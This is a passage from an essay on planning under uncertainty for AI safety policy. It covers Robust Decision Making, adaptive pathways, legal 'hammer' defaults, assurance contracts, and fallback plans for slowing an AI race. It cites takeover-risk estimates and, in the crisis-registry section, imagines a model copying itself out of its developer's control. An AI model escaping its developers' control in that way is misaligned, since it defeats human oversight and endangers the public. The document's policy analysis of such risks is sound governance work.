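| The others would notice cheating | A company cannot account for some of its computing power | Let evaluators inspect records of computing use | Keep release tests that do not rely on rivals' honesty |

The companies could not do all of this at once. Dewar and colleagues suggest a test for which actions are urgent. An action can wait if a signpost will give warning early enough for it to work, or if it would still work after the assumption has failed. Otherwise planners should consider acting now.

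Suppose each company needs four months to set up its own testing, but a refusal by Congress usually becomes clear only six weeks before the waiver expires. The companies would therefore have to set up the testing before they see any warning. They would also need to agree on a plan for four members in advance, because a company can leave overnight. Telling customers about the change might take a day, so it can wait.

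Hedging can also cause the failure that planners fear. Dewar and colleagues compare this to backing away from a wild animal to get a head start, which may provoke it to attack. In 1961, American officials similarly worried that preparing nuclear test sites would look like resuming tests. In the example, a company that buys extra computing power in case the pledge collapses gives its rivals reason to think it is about to leave. Setting up its own safety tests doesn't send that signal, because the tests would not help it race. Hedges that give no competitive advantage are therefore usually better for a plan that depends on trust.

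### Robust Decision Making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed Robust Decision Making for problems where people cannot agree on how likely different futures are. Its aim, according to Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, is to improve decisions without first having to improve predictions. It borrows the search for vulnerable assumptions from Dewar's method and uses computers to do much of the searching:

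1. Planners and the people affected agree on their goals, the available actions, the main uncertainties and a model that connects them.
2. A computer runs each candidate plan through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of uncertain conditions.
3. Analysts use statistical software to find the conditions that best separate the futures in which a plan meets its goals from those in which it fails.
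4. Planners compare what each plan gains and gives up, for example in cost and reliability.
5. They revise the plans to cope better with the conditions that caused failure, and run the tests again.

One of the largest applications concerned the Colorado River, which supplies Mexico and nearly 40 million people in seven American states. For a study published in 2012, the states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the main dams, tested the river's management in 23,508 futures. These combined different river flows, water demands and operating rules. One goal was to keep Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet.

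The existing rules were likely to miss that goal if the river's flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the long term and less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. (A million acre-feet is about 1.2 cubic kilometres.) The analysts then tested four packages of measures such as conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. In the model, managers added a measure only when the reservoirs or recent flows fell below set levels. In the futures with declining supply, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. None of the four packages worked in every future, and the states went ahead with the measures they were least likely to regret.

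The study had identified a real danger. The worst ten-year drought on record ran from 2012 to 2021, with an average flow of 11.8 million acre-feet a year, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach (Methods)* (2026). The agency later used similar methods to develop replacements for operating rules that expire at the end of 2026. The Bureau's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the agency tested what range of flows each option could handle and which flows would make it fail. For the final analysis, it simulated each option with 400 sequences of river flow, according to the website of RiverWare, the modelling software.

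One option would probably let Lake Powell, the other main reservoir, fall below 3,500 feet in any ten-year drought averaging less than 11.9 million acre-feet of water a year. A repeat of the 2012–2021 drought would therefore probably make the option fail. Officials could learn this without agreeing on how likely such a drought was.

The same approach works for the five companies. A planner can try many values for the two probabilities, instead of arguing about whether 0.9 and 0.8 are right, and look for the point at which Plan A overtakes Plan B.

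| Waiver | How reliable each company must be for Plan A to win |
|---|---|
| Four renewals, each with probability 0.8 | Plan A cannot win |
| Four renewals, each with probability 0.9 | Above 0.95 |
| Four renewals, each with probability 0.95 | Above 0.91 |
| One renewal with probability 0.8 | Above 0.91 |
| Permanent waiver | Above 0.87 |

Even if every company kept the pledge, Plan A would succeed at most 41 per cent of the time, because it needs four waiver renewals and each has a 0.8 chance of passing. Strengthening the pledge would therefore leave Plan A worse than Plan B until somebody fixed the waiver. If the waiver were permanent, companies with a reliability of 0.9 would be good enough.

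The planner can also add some of the hedges to Plan A, making a new Plan C. If these hedges reduce the result by 10 points when everything holds and preserve 30 points when something fails, Plan C is worth 90 or 30. Its expected value is about 44.5, almost the same as Plan B's. Plan C's advantage is clearer when the plans are compared by regret, the gap between a plan's result and the best result any of the plans would have given in the same future.

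| | Regret if all conditions hold | Regret if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0 | 40 |
| Plan B | 40 | 0 |
| Plan C | 10 | 10 |

Plan C is the best of the three when the probability that everything holds is between 0.25 and 0.75, and it is never more than 10 points behind the best plan. The planner therefore doesn't need a precise estimate, although the original estimate of 0.24 falls just outside this range. In Lempert's method, a plan is robust if it does well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, even if it is rarely the best.

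### Dynamic adaptive policy pathways

A plan that lasts for decades may need several changes of course, and an early choice can rule out a later one. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues in the Netherlands developed dynamic adaptive policy pathways to deal with this. As Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, explain, a policy reaches its "adaptation tipping point" when conditions have changed so much that it no longer meets its objectives. The procedure is roughly as follows:

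1. For each policy, work out the conditions in which it would stop being good enough.
2. List the policies that could replace it at that point, including any that earlier decisions would have ruled out.
3. Draw the possible sequences as a map, often in the style of a metro map, with time or changing conditions along one side. Each line is a policy, and planners can change lines where one ends.
4. Choose what to do first, which later options to keep open and which signals should prompt a change.

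Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, tried the method by producing an adaptive, long-term water management plan for the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. They concluded that the approach was worth using and testing further. This was a demonstration by the method's inventors, so it shows that planners can draw such a map for a complicated river system, but not that doing so will make the delta safer.

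Later work at RAND on the Colorado River produced a similar map with specific quantities. On one route, managers would gain 2.1 million acre-feet a year by 2030 through new supplies or lower demand. They would then review the river's flow and their own expectations, and if both pointed to a severe decline, they would raise the total to more than 3.6 million during the next decade. The analysis also found that the measures in the 2012 study would probably not be enough if managers thought a severe decline about 30 per cent likely. Managers would then need to consider larger changes, such as water markets.

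A map for the five companies might begin like this:

| Policy | When it stops working | What could replace it | What must be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint speed limit under the waiver | The waiver lapses, or fewer than four companies remain | Each company's own safeguards, or a speed limit set by law | Working safeguards and a draft law |
| Each company's own safeguards | A company gains too much by dropping them | A speed limit set by law | Evidence of which safeguards work |
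| Speed limit set by law | Foreign companies catch up | An international agreement | A way to verify that other countries comply |

The last column matters most, because an option that takes too long to prepare won't be available when it is needed. If a law takes 18 months to pass and the first renewal is due after 12, its supporters must start six months before the waiver takes effect for it to pass in time. If they wait until Congress refuses a renewal, the companies' own safeguards will have to cover the 18 months until the law passes.

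The companies could also lose that option by accident. If a joint body tested everyone's models, each company might dismiss its own testers to save money. If the waiver then lapsed, the joint testing could end with nobody left to replace it. Keeping some of those testers would look wasteful while the waiver lasted.

*Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker, 2016) concluded that the two methods complement each other. Robust Decision Making is better at finding the conditions that cause trouble, while Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways helps planners decide how to respond over time. For a small plan, a planner could do much of this on paper.

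### Where the methods can mislead

All the values in the example are guesses, but some wrong guesses matter much more than others. Plan B beats Plan A even if its safeguards preserve only about 13 points after a failure, instead of the assumed 40. The assumption that failures are independent matters more. If one election decides all four renewals, the chance that they all pass could be 0.8 instead of 0.41. If the companies tend to leave together in a crisis, the chance that all five stay could be 0.81. The chance that all the renewals pass and all the companies stay is then about 0.65, which makes Plan A worth about 65, compared with 53 for Plan B. Plan C would still beat both, with 69.

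A planner should therefore spend more time on what might cause several failures at once than on whether a company's reliability is 0.88 or 0.92. Assumption-Based Planning gives little help with this, because it normally covers one failure at a time. Nine conditions can fail in 511 combinations, and Dewar and colleagues argue that working through them all would paralyse the planners, though they allow exceptions for combinations that clearly need special attention. Plans that depend on coordination will often need that exception, since one departure can lead to others. The work may still be manageable. If the five companies are alike, a planner mainly needs to know how many remain and whether the waiver is still in force, which leaves only 12 cases.

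An assumption that nobody has noticed is harder to deal with. Dewar advises planners to show the list to outsiders and tell them it contains every load-bearing assumption the planners could think of. Outsiders often add something that seems obvious to them. But finding an assumption late may not help much. In 2000, Dewar's team told a manufacturer that its plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was taken aback and agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished.

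The methods also reveal little about some plans. When the RAND team examined a list of all the equipment improvements the army wanted, regardless of cost, it found only very general assumptions, because the army had not yet had to choose between the items. A company's safety policy could have the same problem if it promises every sensible precaution but never states which products the company would delay to keep that promise.

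There is little evidence that any of these methods leads to better outcomes. Dewar and colleagues admit that no short-term test can prove that a planning method works, and that even following a plan for years would not settle the question without a rival plan for comparison. They judge their method a success because planners found it useful, but planners can find a method useful without getting better results. Dewar adds that it is hard to count the surprises a method has prevented. Researchers have tested some of Robust Decision Making's tools with users, but that is easier than finding out whether the resulting plans worked.

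The Colorado River negotiations are mixed evidence for Robust Decision Making, whose supporters hope that people who disagree about the future can still agree on a plan that works in many futures. The seven states had good analysis of when the river's management would fail, and years to use it, but according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations*, they never reached consensus on long-term operations. Myskow (2026), in *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River*, reported in June that their talks were deadlocked during the river's worst water year on record.

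In August the federal government decided for the states, adopting a ten-year framework but setting detailed rules only for 2027 and 2028, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026). The department also reported that both main reservoirs had just hit record lows. The states might have done even worse without the analysis, but knowing when the river would run short did not settle who should take less water. Similarly, AI companies could agree on every signpost and still disagree about who should slow down.

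Signposts also need people to watch them. Mengesha, who recommends Robust Decision Making for AI companies' safety policies, warns that without steady funding, monitoring becomes periodic check-ins that give no early warning. Even a clear warning achieves nothing if the people who receive it would rather not act. Mengesha therefore suggests that companies put up bonds in advance that they would lose if they ignored their own triggers.

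## Legal defaults and fallback plans that preserve some protection

Bonds would give a company a reason to act on its own warnings. A legislature can go further and decide in advance what happens if nobody acts. The US Congress did this in 1984, after EPA had issued its first main rules on hazardous waste two years late. Congress set new deadlines for EPA's treatment standards and added what lawyers call a hammer provision, which would automatically ban companies from disposing of the waste on land if EPA missed a deadline.

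### The hammer of 1984

When a regulator misses an ordinary deadline for a rule, the industry gains time, and the people the rule would protect have to sue and often win only a later deadline. The hammer provision gave chemical companies a reason to want EPA to finish on time, because they needed a treatment standard to keep using landfills.

After each date, waste could still go into a landfill, pond or injection well if the company had treated it to EPA's standard or shown that it would stay in place for as long as it was hazardous. Congress named the most worrying wastes itself and told EPA to rank the rest by danger and volume, then deal with the worst third first.

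| Waste | Deadline | What happened without a standard | EPA published its rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | 8 November 1986 | Ban | 7 November 1986 |
| Wastes that California already restricted | 8 July 1987 | Ban | 8 July 1987 |
| Worst third of the rest | 8 August 1988 | Limits on landfills and ponds | 17 August 1988 |
| Second third | 8 June 1989 | Limits on landfills and ponds | 23 June 1989 |
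| Last third, and anything left over | 8 May 1990 | Ban | 1 June 1990 |

EPA issued all five rules by the deadline or within a month of it, a great improvement on being two years late. The hammer may not be the only reason, because the law also made EPA's priorities clear.

The middle two deadlines had a "soft hammer". If EPA set no standard, a company could still use a landfill or pond that met stricter technical requirements, provided it certified that it had found no practical way to treat the waste. EPA left many of the wastes covered by these deadlines without standards until 1990, when the complete ban was about to apply, even though it had ranked some of them among the worst. This suggests that a milder default puts less pressure on a regulator, though EPA may also have delayed standards for the wastes that were hardest to treat.

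Working quickly somewhat reduced the quality of EPA's rules. EPA had proposed to take account of the risk each waste posed, but its 1986 rule relied on what the best available treatment could achieve. In *Hazardous Waste Treatment Council v. EPA* (1989), a federal appeals court held that approach lawful but found EPA's explanation inadequate. In *Chemical Waste Management v. EPA* (1992), the same court overturned part of the 1990 rule because EPA had let companies dilute some corrosive and flammable wastes without dealing with the toxic substances in them. Congress reversed part of that decision in 1996. The deadlines don't fully explain these problems, since courts also overturn rules that agencies had ample time to write.

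The law also let EPA postpone a ban for up to two years if the country lacked the capacity to treat a waste, and EPA did so for dioxins and some dilute solvents. Without that power, companies might have had nowhere lawful to send the waste, and some would probably have dumped it.

A similar law for AI might forbid companies to release models above a certain capability until a regulator had issued a safety test. But any test would lift the ban, even a poor one. EPA could correct a weak treatment standard a few years later, whereas a weak AI test could allow the release of a model that its developer might lose control of, and the harm could be irreversible. Such a law would therefore need to set a minimum standard for the test as well as a deadline.

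### Defaults too harsh to survive

A legislature can repeal the defaults it writes. In 1997 Congress adopted a formula that automatically cut Medicare's payments to doctors if spending on their services grew too fast. Congress allowed one cut, in 2002, then passed 17 laws to prevent others and abolished the formula in 2015. It similarly moved the railway deadline when a shutdown became imminent.

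Regulators may also soften a default. Under the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, if EPA was 18 months late with an emission standard for an industry, each plant had to apply for its own limits. When the 18 months ran out for many industries in 2002, EPA gave plants two more years to complete most of the application. An environmental group sued, and EPA agreed in a settlement to a shorter timetable.

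A harsher default can be a weaker threat if the legislature is more likely to repeal it, because companies discount the threat by the chance of repeal. A default that would cost an industry 10 and has a 20 per cent chance of repeal has an expected cost of 8, while one that would cost 50 but has a 90 per cent chance of repeal has an expected cost of only 5.

Some harsh defaults do take effect, which can also be a failure. In 2011 Congress scheduled about $1.2 trillion in automatic spending cuts over ten years, designed to be so unpleasant that a special committee would agree on something better. The committee failed to agree, and after Congress postponed the cuts by two months, they began in March 2013. Each party disliked the cuts but evidently preferred them to the other party's terms.

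As a compromise, planners can apply moderate restrictions first and a ban later. The 1984 waste law did this to give companies time to build treatment plants before the ban took effect. Planners can also choose a default that hurts the people who can end the delay. A ban on releasing new AI models would pressure AI companies, whereas shutting down models that hospitals already use would mostly hurt patients, and Congress would quickly reverse it.

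### Commitments in layers

Only a legislature can enact a hammer provision, a default rule that takes effect if a regulator misses a deadline, and the slowdown in AI may have to begin before any legislature acts. Planners can still divide a plan into layers with different conditions. Each company carries out one part whatever the others do, promises another only if enough others join, and leaves the rest to law.

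Suppose five companies' own safeguards are worth eight points of protection each, a joint limit is worth 30, and a law is worth another 30, for a total of 100. Each company keeps its own safeguards with probability 0.9 and signs the joint limit with probability 0.9. The joint limit takes effect if at least four sign, and the law passes with probability 0.3. If the layers don't affect one another, the expected protection is

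5 × 8 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.92 + 30 × 0.3 = 73

If the companies instead put everything into one package that needs all five signatures and the law, the expected protection is 100 × 0.59 × 0.3, or about 18. The numbers are invented, and the calculation gives a limit with four members the same value as one with five, but it would take large errors to close the gap.

Companies acting alone often preserve little protection. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training on new models after the hacking incidents they disclosed in July 2026, but largely resumed it once they had strengthened their safeguards.

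In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which models how quickly AI could take over AI research, estimates the value of some other voluntary steps. Anthropic has committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new model to help build later ones. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

| Step | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
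|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are medians from very wide ranges, and the estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it covers every small improvement. On these figures, the experiment would provide about a quarter of the law's delay. A careless rival close behind could reduce that by reaching the milestones first. Delaying a model's main training run by six weeks while other research continues would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low.

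A company deciding what to promise on its own should consider how much protection each measure gives, as well as whether it can keep the promise without help from others. A long pause in one activity may give less protection than a short pause in another.

### Promises that wait for enough signatures

The conditional layer can be an assurance contract, in which a promise binds only if a set number of others make it too. Crowdfunding sites do this when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target. Some American states have agreed by statute to give their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once states with a majority of electors have joined. By 2024, the members had 209 of the 270 electors they needed. The condition may go unmet for years, so a plan needs the unconditional layer in the meantime.

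To see how the contract helps, suppose five companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each company that holds back gives up 2.5 and provides a benefit of 1 to every company, including itself. A company that holds back alone has a net loss of 1.5, but if all five hold back, each has a net gain of 2.5.

The five companies could sign a contract that binds them only if all five sign. Each company loses nothing by signing if another refuses, and gains 2.5 if all sign. A company that understands this has no reason to refuse, since the contract removes the risk of holding back alone.

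Any one company can block a contract that needs all five signatures. If each company independently signs with probability 0.9, all five sign only 59 per cent of the time. If the contract needs only four signatures, that rises to 92 per cent, but the fifth company can then keep racing. It gains 4, while the four that hold back gain 1.5 each. Every company would like to be the fifth, so they may all wait for the others to sign. The Montreal Protocol reduced a similar temptation by restricting trade with countries that hadn't joined. A law that imposed the limit on the fifth company would remove the temptation.

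Alexander Tabarrok proposed another remedy in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (1998). If too few companies sign, the organiser pays a bonus to those that did; if the contract succeeds, the organiser pays nothing. In the version that needs all five companies, signing is the better choice whatever a company expects the others to do, because it gets either the bonus or the benefit of the agreement. But a bonus that a charity could afford would hardly matter to companies this large.

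An assurance contract helps people join, but it needs a penalty to keep them from breaking it. In the example, a company that breaks the contract after all five have signed gains 1.5, so the penalty must be larger than that. Rival AI companies that signed a contract to limit training speed would also risk violating antitrust law. A government could instead pass a law limiting training speed that takes effect when other countries pass similar laws.

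### A registry of plans for a crisis

Companies can also make themselves more predictable without promising one another anything. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority, where AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for what they would do in particular emergencies. An independent technical panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios.

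Each plan would state what triggers a response, what the organisation would do, and what money or staff it has set aside. For a model that copies itself out of its developer's control, a company might promise to tell the authority within hours and stop related training, while a cloud provider might promise to suspend the accounts the model was using. The authority would compare the plans to find gaps, such as two organisations that each expect the other to warn hospitals. The scenarios could be public, with the responses shared only with the organisations that need them.

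Mengesha would reward good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. The bonds would add a penalty for ignoring a trigger, but they would have to be large. If a delay would cost a company $2 billion and the authority could prove a breach half the time, the bond would have to exceed $4 billion, and few companies would volunteer for that. A smaller bond might still make them prepare, because preparing costs much less than delaying a product.

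The bond also gives companies a reason to file triggers that are vague or unlikely to be met. The panel's scoring is meant to prevent this, so the registry depends heavily on the panel's independence. The offer of lighter regulation, which is a relaxing exemption, creates a further risk because a company could earn it with a well-written plan that it never intends to carry out.

Mengesha warns that plans could exist only on paper, that the panel could choose the wrong scenarios, that participants could mistake filing a plan for being prepared, and that companies or officials could take control of the process. Regular exercises would probably expose more of these problems than reading the plans would. For example, if a company has promised to stop a training run within an hour, the authority can ask it to demonstrate that on an ordinary working day.

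Mengesha thinks the registry could start with just a small set of scenarios, a few willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises. It could begin in one country, between two governments or among a few companies, as long as they use compatible formats. Protection would decline gradually if participants left, because those remaining would still know one another's plans.

### Fallback plans written for AI

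Several researchers have written plans for what to do if nobody slows the race. Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) grades plans by political will, meaning how much governments and companies are prepared to do. He estimates that the risk of AI taking over ranges from 7 per cent under Plan A to 75 per cent under Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes an effort. He concludes that people should mainly work on Plans C and D, which depend on AI companies' staff and leaders.

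The AI Futures Project puts more weight on an international deal. Its scenario *AI 2040*, which Greenblatt co-wrote, recommends an agreement under which companies publish all their AI research and governments check that everyone keeps to the limits. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to this in 2029, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at everything) doesn't arrive until 2040.

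The people recommending the deal do not expect it to happen. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that they give it a 3 to 15 per cent chance, and that they see about a 48 per cent chance that it would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk of failure were the same each year, that would be about 6 per cent annually. Together, the two estimates give only a 2 to 8 per cent chance that the deal happens and lasts a decade intact. Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on. That is a fair criticism of the scenario as a test, but it also makes the fallback more important.

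Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race, the United States should fall back to Plan B, which is to resume development as slowly as it can without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

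Another proposal starts at home. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that the American government begin with simple rules and move to better ones as it learns to enforce them:

1. A temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including models that companies use only internally.
2. Minimum shares of computing power for harmless uses, perhaps 70 per cent for serving customers and 25 per cent for safety research that companies publish. This would leave 5 per cent for everything else.
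3. As an alternative to those minimum shares, a rule that companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.
4. A maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would check.

They consider the last rule ideal but think it would be hard to carry out well. Their example limit is a 1 per cent existential risk per month, which adds up to about 11 per cent over a year. The pause at the beginning could easily last longer than planned, as the funding pauses in virus research did.

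Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to obtain a deal that binds both countries. The obvious way to throttle China's AI industry is to restrict its supply of chips. The United States must also promise to lift the restrictions if China agrees to the deal, because otherwise China gains nothing by agreeing.

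| Plan | What it depends on | When to switch | What protection remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's Plan A | Strong international cooperation, giving about ten years for safety work | Governments will not cooperate | Plan B |
| Greenblatt's Plan B | The American government securing one to three years | The government will not act | Plan C |
| Greenblatt's Plan C | A leading company spending a lead of two to nine months on safety | The company will not give up its lead | Plan D |
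| Greenblatt's Plan D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | The company stops supporting the team | Almost none |
| AI Futures Project's deal | The United States and China agreeing and checking each other | Talks fail and China seems set on racing | The slowest American pace that keeps the lead |
| Domestic rules first | American law and independent auditors | China is willing to join, or refuses | The domestic rules, while the American lead allows |
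| Goldstein and Salib's deal | A threat that China believes and wants to end | China refuses | The restrictions themselves |

Greenblatt's grades describe circumstances. He doesn't name events that should prompt a switch between plans, so the switch points in his rows are inferred from the grades. A company's leaders could spend months hoping for more political will and use up the lead that Plan C needs.

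The switch to Plan B is also hard to time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If American companies needed two months to restart their research, the government would have about four months to decide whether the talks had failed. Nuclear test ban negotiators had almost three years between 1958 and 1961 and did not finish. China could also prolong the talks to use up the American lead.

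Lifland and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that if American companies slow down, China would slow down too, because Chinese companies would have less advanced models to learn from and less worth stealing. How much China would slow down is uncertain. Before pausing, a government that relied on this effect should set a date for reviewing the talks.

Goldstein and Salib's plan avoids this difficulty, because the restrictions continue if talks fail and the United States loses less by waiting. The snapback in the Iran agreement worked similarly. But the plan depends on the American government keeping the restrictions available. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes American technology controls in December 2026 as poised between bargaining with China and robustly enforcing the chip limits, with a middle course most likely. If the government gives up its controls for a trade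 concession, it can't use them again to slow AI. And if China expects the restrictions to last for years, it has more reason to make its own chips, which would gradually weaken the threat.

If any of these plans succeeds, the United States will eventually lose its lead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give it up, and *AI 2040* describes dozens of companies catching up. If Goldstein and Salib are right about what China will accept, any deal will require that concession.

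A smaller deal may be more realistic. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, considers a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but sees a possible opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. Scher and colleagues also propose stages leading up to their full agreement, which would ban the largest training runs and require inspection of large groups of AI chips. Stages help only if each is useful on its own. A chip inventory would be useful on its own because governments would still know roughly where the chips were for a while after a deal collapsed.

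Even a full agreement needs a way to decide what happens next. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the scenario explains in detail how governments would see all use of computing power, but contains no decision procedures. Inspectors might report that a company had broken a limit, and the two governments could then disagree about whether to punish it, renegotiate or leave. Agreeing in advance how to make that decision is part of the fallback plan.

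### Does a fallback weaken the first plan?

The main objection to these fallbacks is that people try less hard when they know they have a second chance. In *How backup plans can harm goal pursuit*, Shin and Milkman (2016) found experimentally that people who had thought about a backup plan did worse at a task, apparently because they wanted the original goal less. The tasks were small and the participants worked alone, so the result is weak evidence about governments. But the short extensions of the American cyberthreat law also support the objection, since they made it easier for both sides to go on disagreeing.

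A fallback can also make a rival suspicious. If American officials spend the talks preparing to outpace China, Chinese officials may conclude that the talks are a cover.

Some campaigners want AI companies that take the danger seriously to stop at once, whatever their rivals do. Scott Alexander argues against this strategy, "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA), in *Against SURA* (2026). He wants people to work as hard as they can for a global pause but keep a competent backup, in which the careful companies use any lead they have over the careless ones to do safety research, and release their own systems at the last moment before the others overtake them. He calls this backup dangerous but thinks it hard to find anything better if no pause comes in time. He accuses some opponents of giving it up for little or no improvement in the chance of a pause.

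Whether he is right depends on how likely the first plan is. Greenblatt estimates the risk at 7 per cent with a strong international deal and 75 per cent with hardly any effort. Suppose a prepared fallback would bring a risk of 40 per cent.

| Chance of a deal | Risk with no fallback | Risk with a fallback | How far the fallback could lower the chance of a deal before it did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
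| 15% | 65% | 35% | To zero |
| 50% | 41% | 24% | To zero |
| 90% | 14% | 10% | To about 79% |

If the deal has a 15 per cent chance of success, the top of the AI Futures Project's range for its own deal, the fallback is worth having even if it removes any chance of the deal. If the deal has a 90 per cent chance, the fallback does harm if it lowers that chance by more than about 11 percentage points. The objection is therefore strong only for plans that are likely to succeed. However, this result depends on the 40 per cent, which is invented. If the fallback reduced the risk only to 70 per cent, and the deal had a 15 per cent chance without it, the fallback would do harm once it cut that chance to about 8 per cent.

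Going without a fallback also may not keep other parties in an agreement. The United States was poorly prepared to resume nuclear testing in 1961, and the Soviet Union resumed anyway. If anything, the lack of American preparation made the Soviet decision easier.

The objection is stronger against some fallbacks than others. Alexander's fallback works best if the careful companies are as far ahead as possible, but getting ahead looks like racing, and a deal with China may require them to give up that lead. Preparing the fallback then conflicts with pursuing the deal. Outside testing, better security and crisis plans avoid this conflict because they would also be useful under a deal and give nobody a reason to leave it.

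Planners can also make the fallback unattractive to whoever causes the first plan to fail. A company gains less by abandoning a voluntary limit if it knows that doing so would bring a stricter law. If the only consequence were that its rivals were also released from the limit, it might leave early, hoping to get ahead before they responded.
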